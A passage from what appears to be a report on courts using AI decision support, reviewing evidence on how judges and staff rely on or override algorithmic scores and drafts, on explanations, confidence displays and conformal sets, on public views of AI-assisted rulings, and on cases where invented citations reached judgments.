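The rule also leaves out the judge's duty to decide each case herself. Where the law gives her the decision, a court can use the rule only to set how closely she should read a draft.

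### Changes in law and caseload

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the cases used to set the thresholds and the new cases could have come in any order without changing the statistics. A change in the law immediately breaks this condition. If a new statute required notice by letter, the software could give Penney's file the same score as before, even though the right answer had changed.

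John and colleagues included ten questions on a 2018 change to Indian law and related recent cases. Judges previously had discretion over whether to order a party to carry out a contract, and the amendment made such orders much more common. Accuracy on these questions was between 50% and 70%, compared with 80% to 100% on basic questions about forming a contract, though ten questions are too few to give precise rates. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments outweighed the new rule, which is plausible but untested.

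A change in the mix of cases can raise the error rate among cleared cases even if the law stays the same. Suppose the software clears 60% of violation cases correctly as violations and 10% of other cases wrongly as violations. If 898 of 1,000 cases are violations, it clears 539 correctly and 10 wrongly, an error rate of about 2%. If a new filter on applications reduces the violations to 600 in 1,000, it clears 360 correctly and 40 wrongly, an error rate of 10%. The conformal guarantee for each outcome still holds, but a judge who relied on the old rate would underestimate the errors among cleared cases.

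The 2026 router test could not detect such changes. Saka split the same 1,000 cases at random into one half for setting the thresholds and another for testing them, so both halves covered the same years. A court would have to set its thresholds on past cases and apply them to future ones, so it would be more realistic to test them on cases from a later year.

After a change in the law, the court should send all affected cases for full review until it has enough new decisions to reset the thresholds. Judges also need to decide a random sample of cleared cases in full, because otherwise the court would never discover the errors among them. If the judges find no errors in 59 such cases, the court can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 5%. The court needs a separate sample for each outcome, and a small court could take years to collect 59 cleared cases with a rare outcome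 such as "no violation".

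## How judges respond to algorithmic advice

Sending a doubtful case to a judge helps only if she corrects the software's mistakes and leaves its right answers alone. She may instead accept a wrong output when she would have reached the right answer without it (excessive acceptance), or replace a right output with a wrong answer (a harmful override).

The override rate, the share of outputs that judges change, doesn't show how often judges correct wrong outputs or reject correct ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and three judges each review them all. The first overrides the 100 wrong recommendations, the second overrides 100 correct ones, and the third overrides 50 of each. All three have an override rate of 10%, but the first judge's final decisions contain no errors, the second's contain 200, and the third's contain 100.

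| Reviewer | Recommendations overridden | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Judge B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Judge C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Judges A and B override the software's advice at the same rate, but B ends up with more errors than if she had accepted all of it. Judge C changes very little of the advice and still ends up with fewer errors than the software alone.

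The errors a judge accepts are ambiguous too. Judge A accepted 20 wrong recommendations, but she might have made the same mistakes alone. To measure automation bias, researchers need similar cases that judges decide without the software.

### Judge against machine and judge with machine

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish studies that compare judges with a machine from studies that compare judges working alone with judges who see the machine's advice. A score that predicts better than judges can still fail to improve their decisions, because judges may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

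The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct, mostly failure to appear in court, at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. In simulations, replacing the judges with an algorithm could cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. No judge used the algorithm, so these figures don't measure the effect of giving judges algorithmic advice.

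Laboratory experiments have found that algorithmic advice has modest effects. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's prediction. In another, people who saw the algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but they would have been more accurate if they had simply copied the recommendations. Neither experiment reproduces a courtroom, where a judge also hears the parties and is accountable for the decision.

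### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on judges comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can be released without a deposit (a signature bond). A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risks of failure to appear, new crime and new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for one of the two options.

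*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. Judges saw the algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases, but the researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
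| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, and judges who did not see it reached the same result in 69.9%, so the 75.5% rate alone overstates how much judges relied on the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but the trial's table gives that rate for judges who did not see them.

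Almost the same share of people had to post cash bail in both groups (25.2% and 25.6%). The tool seems to have changed which people had to post it more than how many did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined whether the decisions improved. They counted a signature bond as wrong if the person then misbehaved, and cash bail as wrong if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe how people who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are visible only for cases that judges decided one way.

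Random assignment gets round the problem when the aim is to compare two groups. Let G be the number of people in a group who would behave well on a signature bond. The number of needless cash bails is G minus the people who got a signature bond and did behave well, so:

Wrong decisions = misbehaved on a signature bond + G − behaved well on a signature bond

Researchers don't know G, the number of people in a group who would behave well if granted a signature bond, but randomisation makes it about equal in two groups of the same size. It therefore cancels out when they subtract one group's total of wrong decisions from the other's. Suppose judges grant 750 signature bonds in each group of 1,000. Without the tool, 150 of those people misbehave and 600 behave well, so the judges make 150 + (G − 600) = G − 450 wrong decisions. With the tool, 140 misbehave and 610 behave well, which gives G −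 470 wrong decisions, about 20 fewer.

In the real data, the recommendations made no significant difference to the rate of wrong decisions on any of the three risks. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. Following the tool in every case would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judges' decisions did, which is a reason not to treat their many lenient overrides as mistakes. But when the researchers examined the overrides separately, they found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped judges override it in the right cases.

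The data are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. The same judge also decided cases with and without the tool, and could have learned which facts raise the score and applied that knowledge in every case. This would make the tool's influence look smaller than it was.

### Good and bad departures from scores

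An average across judges can hide large differences between them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, compared the overrides of 62 judges and found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. The researchers collected details from the case reports that might explain the difference. The better judges were less likely to release defendants who faced charges of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is not an especially good predictor of misconduct.

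Both groups of judges used information beyond the score, but only one group's information was useful. A court that discouraged all overrides would therefore lose the good ones along with the bad. It could instead show each judge how her past overrides turned out, although it would know the outcomes only for the people she released. The pattern is only suggestive because it comes from 62 judges.

Since 2003, judges in Virginia have used a risk tool that recommends keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, and Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against another group may explain the racial difference. The judges may also have known facts that the researchers did not, so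 the pattern alone doesn't prove bias.

Some of these departures may have been lawful exercises of discretion. Judges may weigh more than risk at sentencing, so a lenient sentence for a defendant with a job is not a mistake merely because the defendant's risk score is high. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool in every case would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a state weighs less punishment against more reoffending. They also assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

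Judges' discretion can also do harm by widening racial gaps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a study by Albright of Kentucky bail decisions, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced a risk score. The gap grew for two reasons. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the score more closely. This difference between counties can widen the statewide gap even if every judge treats the defendants in her own court alike.

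De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. They may have noticed only the errors that made a sentence seem unfair to them. They may also have noticed no errors and preferred shorter sentences, which would produce the same pattern.

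Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance. They cite high override rates and Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the Virginia tool's influence declined over time. These facts count against the idea that judges follow scores blindly, but they are weaker evidence about excessive acceptance, because a judge can override often and still accept most of the wrong recommendations, as Judge B does.

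### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues observe how experienced staff responded to real scoring errors. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be the subject of another report or enter care. If the score for entering care is 18 or higher, the tool flags the call for investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override the flag.

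For some time after the launch, the system miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores, often returning a zero for families that had a history. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The main analysis covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but their choices matched the scores more closely afterward. Among calls that the correct calculation would have flagged, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

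They followed the tool less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but 57% of those that should not have been flagged. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The outcomes supported their judgment, since more than half of the underestimated families they chose to investigate went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

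Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The hotline workers avoided many errors of omission. They were less successful at avoiding errors of commission, and investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged calls. Except among the highest scores, they treated calls with overestimated scores much like correctly scored ones.

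De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons why the workers could detect errors:

- They heard the call itself, which the tool did not use.
- They could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history when the tool's version had zeros.
- They had made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to read the records.
- They saw only a number. A summary of the facts behind it might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded them not to look at the records.

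The researchers could not test these reasons separately, because the fault was an accident and not an experiment. The "correct" score was itself just a better calculation by the same model, and some recalculated scores used details that changed after the call. The workers also may not have noticed a fault. They may have formed their own view of a family from the call and the records, and that view matched the correct score more closely than the faulty score did.

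The practical lesson for courts is to keep the original material available to the judge, as Ruth Penney's text messages were when the judge corrected the chronology. The workers' experience may be harder to preserve, because a judge appointed after the court adopts the software may never have built a chronology from a file herself.

### From scores to drafts

Research on scores applies only partly to drafts by language models. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias have mostly examined diagnosis, in settings such as aircraft cockpits and hospitals, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Studies of forecasting have more often found algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. A bail score is a forecast, while a draft judgment contains many statements that are already true or false, such as the date of Penney's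 message or the holding of a precedent.

A draft is also harder to reject than a risk score. A judge can disregard a score and decide the case just as quickly, but if she disregards a draft, she or her clerk has to write another. The frequent overrides in bail courts are therefore weak evidence that judges will correct drafts as freely.

A draft can also influence the judge while she is correcting it. In experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, professional judges were susceptible to anchoring. Suppose the software proposes an award of $1,900 for Penney and the judge deducts $400 for the sink, leaving $1,500. The log records an override that looks sensible. But if she had worked out the cost of replacing the stone before seeing any figure, she might have arrived at $1,200. A count of overrides doesn't measure this influence, and the judge may not be aware of it.

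An experiment on debt cases in Los Angeles examined human review of language-model output. When a defendant does not respond to a claim, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, but the court must still check that the papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks seven such requirements. For each, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and quotations from the file.

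The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to 10 minutes for each. The researchers had labeled every case based on three independent human reviews.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
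| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took about a quarter less time, whereas advice did not improve the Dane County judges' decisions. The assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, and its quotations made many of its answers quick to verify.

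But most of the gain came from the assistant. Human review raised the average by only about one point over the assistant alone, a difference Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. On whether the amount requested matched the complaint, students with the assistant did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

The students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. This is direct evidence that they sometimes accepted advice too readily. There were few such cases, and the students gained more by accepting correct advice than they lost by accepting wrong advice.

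Overall accuracy also doesn't show who benefits. Much of the improvement came from students no longer rejecting valid claims, which helps the companies that buy and collect debts. Missed defects harm the debtor, and there is less evidence about them. In the 11 cases with a defect serious enough to block judgment altogether, students caught nine with the assistant and eight without it. They caught 12 of 19 faults in the debtor's address with it and 13 without it. The clearest gain for debtors was in catching requests that exceeded the complaint. Students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it.

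The experiment may understate how much such a tool could help the court. The court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a case. The court granted all 92 requests for judgment in a sample, although the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented it. Staff who miss such defects have more to gain from a tool than students with a checklist and ten minutes. But time pressure also tends to increase over-reliance, so staff with only four minutes may not correct the assistant as well as the students did.

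The students answered short questions with a quotation beside each one, rather than reviewing full drafts. This is closer to Penney's judge checking a date than deciding whether a finished judgment is right. Two earlier experiments that Worledge and colleagues cite used longer texts. In one, law students with access to GPT-4 completed drafting assignments much faster, with little or no change in quality. In the other, AI summaries of legal complaints neither saved students time nor improved their work, but AI highlighting of the original text cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality.

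Most evidence from sitting judges is self-reported. In the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants for about 14 weeks, mainly to revise and translate text. The court told them to verify everything and did not let them use the assistants for the final drafting of judgments. Of the 19 who answered the last survey, 84% said the assistants had been useful without harming their autonomy and judgment, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. Some worried that growing reliance could make them less vigilant.

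The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations, or invented statements, in a project with 893 sessions, and called the problem marginal. That number includes only the errors someone noticed. In the court's own tests, the legal citation assistant invented the first name of an article's author in one of ten answers. The court acknowledges that users may not notice such unusual errors. About 91% of judges' ratings of this assistant were positive. The pilot had no control group, so its results cannot show whether judges relied on the assistants too much.

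### Failures of review in Quebec and the United States

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported on a Quebec fraud judgment of more than $120 million. According to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*, the defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment relies on Supreme Court of Canada cases that do not exist. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. The Superior Court of Québec declines to comment during the appeal, except to say that the judgment predates its pilot. Quebec's courts have since issued joint guidelines on generative AI, as CFJC Today reported.

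A Montreal arbitrator's failure is better established because a court has ruled on it. In August 2025, he dismissed a claim by a clinic and an association of care providers. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that five authorities in his analysis did not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitration award) and that a sixth, a labour tribunal decision, did not support his point. According to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*, the parties had cited none of these, and his own reasoning relied on no other authorities. The losing side discovered the problem when it tried to look them up.

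Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The court found that the original arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the result". Sookman (2026), in *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*, connects the ruling to the principle that a party is truly heard only by the person who decides the case.

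On that finding, the arbitrator had not done the review, so his failure was not a case of automation bias defeating a careful one. The difference between failed review and skipped review also matters for Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, the American federal judges who withdrew filings in 2025 after their staff had used AI. A judge who reads a draft and trusts a false citation may need better tools or more time to check it. But if drafts leave her office before she has read them, the office needs a procedure to prevent that, because a better display of sources would make no difference.

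In all these cases, an opponent or an attorney pointed out the error. Many litigants have nobody to do that. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond to the claim, so an error in a default judgment there is unlikely to reach a newspaper. Invented citations are also unusually easy to confirm, since anyone with a legal database can search for the case. The transcript error in Penney's case would be much harder to find.

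## Whether explanations and stated limits improve reliance and trust

A court can try to help its judges notice errors by changing what the software shows them. It can add reasons or a confidence score, list several possible answers, or hide the output until the judge has given her own answer. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

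Trust is an attitude, and it can rise while decisions get worse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. In the invented example below, reviewers check 100 yes-or-no outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting an output means choosing the opposite one.

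| | Output alone | Output with a fluent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 74 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 14 | 5 |
| All outputs accepted | 80 | 93 |
| Right final decisions, of 100 | 88 | 83 |
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The explanation leads reviewers to accept four more right outputs but also nine more wrong ones, so they make more mistakes overall. A court that chose between the versions only by asking its judges which they trusted more would still choose the one with the explanation.

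These counts don't show how the reviewers would have decided alone. To deal with this, 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) recorded people's answers before and after the advice. Researchers can then measure how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to right advice, and how often people who start with a right answer resist wrong advice.

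For amounts of money, they can use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the advice. Suppose Ruth Penney's judge first writes down $1,200, sees the software's $1,900 and awards $1,500. She has moved $300 of the $700 towards the software's figure, a weight of 43%. This measures how much the software influenced her, but not whether the influence was good.

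In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Most of the evidence therefore concerns non-experts who had already committed to an answer, whereas a judge in a draft-first workflow is an expert who has not yet formed one.

### Explanations

Explanations have a weak record of improving how people rely on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis list two common types as having no effect on appropriate reliance, those that show which factors counted most and those that show similar examples. They add that studies have often found explanations to cause over-reliance. In an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people accepted advice more readily when it was explained, but they were no more accurate.

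The effort of checking is one possible reason. People weigh that effort against what they could gain, and a paragraph of reasons gives them more to read without necessarily making the answer easier to verify. Quotations may have helped the law students in the Los Angeles debt experiment, but the experiment had no version without quotations for comparison.

Agreeing with a result can also make people scrutinize the reasons less, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. In decision-first work, a judge who has already ruled for Penney may never open the photograph that supposedly proves faulty fitting.

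An explanation could instead warn about the software's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay Americans to grant or refuse parole from short profiles. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations and made half of them wrong, so a participant who always followed them would have been 50% accurate.

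The table gives the average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates, regardless of which accuracy was higher. The last column, added for comparison, gives the gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Average gap, in points | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 60.2% | 26.6 | 27 |
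| With recommendation | 16 | 59.4% | 16.7 | 19 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 59.8% | 11.1 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced bias, but chance could produce the whole pattern. With eight decisions, each person saw only four candidates from each group, so changing one answer moved the gap by 25 percentage points. The researchers report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. An experiment with equal numbers of decisions could show whether the explanations reduce bias.

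They also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time overall must be right in more than half of their combined refusals. The 45% is probably an average of individual participants' rates, some based on only one or two refusals.

### JudgmentLens and links to the source

*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a reading tool for people in China who have to understand a court judgment without legal training. The tool turns the judgment into a summary, a timeline and a diagram that connects evidence to the ruling, and it answers questions. Its claims link to the paragraphs they come from, so readers can go straight to the source.

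Sixteen lay readers tested JudgmentLens. Each read one 14-page theft judgment as a PDF and another in the tool, then answered five questions. With the tool, the average time fell from 14.7 to 10.4 minutes, and readers' ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.95 to 5.45 out of 7. The evidence that they actually understood more is weaker. Their scores on the questions rose from 7.75 to 8.81 out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 2.24, so it may be due to chance.

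The experiment also could not measure appropriate reliance. The researchers had checked the AI's content against the judgments by hand, so readers had few errors, if any, to catch. Judges would instead use such links to find mistakes in a draft before signing it. One participant complained that a link sometimes opened several related passages and that finding the right one meant reading them all, which would matter to judges too.

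### Displayed confidence and sets of answers

The evidence on confidence scores is limited. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance, but they cite only one study. Even a well-calibrated score is hard for a judge to use if she has information that the software lacks, a problem that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses in detail.

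Suppose the software gives Penney an 80% chance of deserving to win, which is odds of 4 to 1. At the hearing, an expert gives evidence that is six times as likely if a hot pan caused the crack than if the fitting did. If the cause decides the case, the odds drop to 4 to 6, or 40%, and a judge who kept to the 80% would probably decide wrongly. But if the software had already taken the expert's report into account, applying the factor of six would count the same evidence twice. The judge therefore needs to know what the score is based on.

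Labels in words can also mislead. JudgmentLens displays a label called "AI Confidence", which summarises how well the judgment's text supports an answer. A reader could easily mistake it for the probability that the answer is right.

A conformal prediction set is a list of answers built to include the right one at a chosen rate, and it is longer when the model is less certain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 lay participants. They had to name an object in a picture shown for about a fifth of a second, identify the emotion in an online comment, or say what kind of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw conformal sets. The researchers set both kinds of list to contain the right answer equally often.

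In all three tasks, people answered more accurately with conformal sets than with three-item lists or no help. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-item lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, but they did not consistently save time. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on emotions, so people using the sets still did worse than the model alone. This was also true for names but not for pictures.

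*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 600 people labelled ordinary images less accurately with conformal sets than with a fixed number of top predictions. The number of possible labels may explain why this result was less favourable than that of Cresswell and colleagues. They offered 10 or 20 labels, and their sets contained fewer than three on average. The larger experiment used about 1,000 labels, and sets for difficult images could be large.

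Hullman and colleagues argue that the statistical guarantee doesn't automatically produce gains, because a set of possible answers doesn't rank them. Suppose a judge thinks theft has a 1/2 chance of being the right charge, fraud 1/3 and embezzlement 1/6. The software returns "fraud or embezzlement" with 95% coverage. She might split the 95% between those two in proportion to her earlier estimates, giving fraud about 63%, embezzlement 32% and theft 5%. But the 95% is an average over many cases. If the software often leaves out the right charge in cases like this one, the chance that theft is right is higher than 5%.

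Sets are even less informative when a case has only two possible outcomes. The judge sees either one answer or both, and "both" looks the same whether the model's probability is 52% or 70%.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a court that chose software by its judges' satisfaction would probably reject these designs.

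Reducing over-reliance is not enough if people start to reject good advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 lay people recruited online. Each participant estimated the risk that 50 defendants would break their release terms, in steps of 10%. One group never saw the algorithm's estimate. The other two groups answered first. One of them always saw the estimate and could then revise the answer. The other saw it only when a second model predicted that it would improve the answer, which happened in 37% of cases.

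The score below is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

| Arrangement | Average score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | None offered |
| Answer first, then always see the advice | 0.770 | 31% |
| Answer first, then see the advice only when it is likely to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Algorithm alone | About 0.80 | Not applicable |

Workers who answered first and then always saw the advice did better than workers without advice, but they accepted less than a third of it and remained less accurate than the algorithm. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering first, since no group saw the advice before answering. But in an earlier experiment that Noti and Chen cite, answering first produced the most accurate predictions of the arrangements tested.

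All these scores are modest. In the wider dataset, 29.8% of defendants broke their release terms. If the test cases had the same rate, a program that predicted a 30% risk for every defendant would score about 0.79, higher than any of the three groups of workers scored and almost as high as the algorithm's score.

Selective advice also changed the mix of mistakes. Workers who saw the advice selectively wrongly classed fewer compliant defendants as likely violators than workers who always saw it (23% rather than 38%), but they missed more of the actual violators (51% rather than 42%). A court would have to decide whether it wanted that trade-off. It would also have to accept software that sometimes withheld its estimate from the judge, who would soon learn to take a missing estimate as a sign of agreement.

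Before seeing the software's analysis, a judge could answer a single question instead of deciding the whole case. In Penney's case, the judge could record whether she thinks the notice was in time and which document proves it. This takes a minute and commits her less than a full ruling would. The court could also compare her first answer with her final one to measure how much she relies on the software in ordinary work.

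### How the public sees AI-assisted decisions

Parties and the public cannot directly see how carefully a judge reviews a draft, so their opinion of the process depends largely on what the court tells them about it.

In surveys and experiments, people generally prefer human judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans found risk scores for parole unacceptable and 42% found them acceptable. Telling people that an AI system made a decision can itself lower their ratings of it. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 264 people rate a legal decision and varied what they were told about who had made it. Those told that it came from an AI judge rated its procedure and treatment of people as significantly less fair.

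Courts can narrow this gap without changing who decides. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. People's preference for human judges seemed to come more from expecting accuracy and thorough consideration than from thinking a machine would fail to understand the parties.

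Human review has an even larger effect. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a human considered an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the fairness gap disappeared, even if the human gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

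The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. A court could gain public acceptance by announcing that a judge reviews every draft, even if she spends only thirty seconds on each. High fairness ratings are therefore no evidence that the court's review works. The court would do better to publish how long judges spend on drafts and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

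Participants in these experiments rated decisions as outsiders. A litigant who has lost her home or her claim may care much more than they would about whether anyone read her evidence. The Nuffield Foundation's research review *AI and justice* (2026) found that evaluations of AI in justice have covered efficiency and task performance well, but fairness, comprehension and lived experience too little.

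Fine, Le and Miller analysed 381 judges' answers to a question about whether AI could remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions. Many of the judges' concerns were about AI making bias worse or replacing judges. These answers measure trust rather than reliance, and a judge who distrusts AI in general may still accept a particular draft when she is short of time.

### What a useful statement of limits contains

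Many AI tools carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. The warning is true, but it doesn't help a judge choose which drafts to read closely. If 20 of 100 drafts contain an error and all 100 carry the warning, a draft with the warning still has a 20% chance of containing an error.

A specific notice can help a judge identify the drafts more likely to contain errors. Suppose the software reports an unread document in 25 of the 100 drafts, and 12 of those 25 contain errors. The error rate is then 48% among drafts with that notice and about 11% among the others. A specific notice also shows the judge what to check, as in the example below for the draft in Penney's invented claim.

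| Type of limit | Entry in the notice | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did not read | It used the transcript of the fitter's evidence and not the recording. In one sentence, the word could be "did" or "didn't". | Play that sentence |
| Which facts are disputed | Penney blames the fitting and Dunmore blames a hot pan. The only evidence of the cause is a photograph of the crack. | Question the fitter or ask for an expert's report |
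| Which authority is unsettled | *Hale v. Orchard Kitchens* is the only case that treats a text message as written notice. No appeal court has considered the point. | Read paragraph 12 and hear both parties on it |
| What would change the output | The claim fails if the text message was not valid notice, or if Penney has to prove the cause and cannot. The award rises to $1,900 if the contract covered the sink. | Decide these points before reviewing the rest |

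The first entry would have given the judge a reason to play the recording of the fitter's words, which she originally accepted without listening to it. It also helps her interpret a confidence score by showing which evidence the score leaves out.

The software can't produce all four entries equally well. The list of unread material should come from the system's log of files, pages and failed conversions, because a language model's account of what it read could be as unreliable as its account of why it reached an answer. Software can find many disputed facts by comparing the claim with the reply. It can find out what would change the output by changing one fact at a time and running the case again. Unsettled authority is the hardest entry, because a search that misses a contrary precedent will make the law look settled.

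A specific notice also has risks. A judge may assume that anything it doesn't mention is reliable. If it lists thirty minor doubts, she may stop reading it. A court could limit the first page to the few doubts most likely to change the result and put the rest on a second page.

No experiment seems to compare specific notices with general warnings, so the case for specific notices is inferred from related designs. A court could test them on closed files with planted errors, some covered by the notice and some not. One group of judges would see a general warning and the other the specific notice. The court would count how many errors of each kind each group caught and how many correct statements it changed. If judges with the specific notice caught more of the listed errors but fewer of the others, the notice would be drawing their attention away from unlisted errors, and the court could decide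 whether that trade-off was acceptable.

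## How judges' corrections become training data

The judge in Ruth Penney's case corrected one judgment when she took $400 for a sink off the proposed award. Unless somebody changes the software, it will make the same mistake in the next claim with an inflated quote. Engineers can retrain the model on the judge's corrections or change the instructions, sources and thresholds around it, but either way they need a good record of what she did.

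### What to record

The table shows a full correction record for the draft judgment in Penney's invented claim.

| Entry | In Penney's claim | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Contract, claim form, quote, photographs, messages, transcript | Shows whether the software could have found the right answer |
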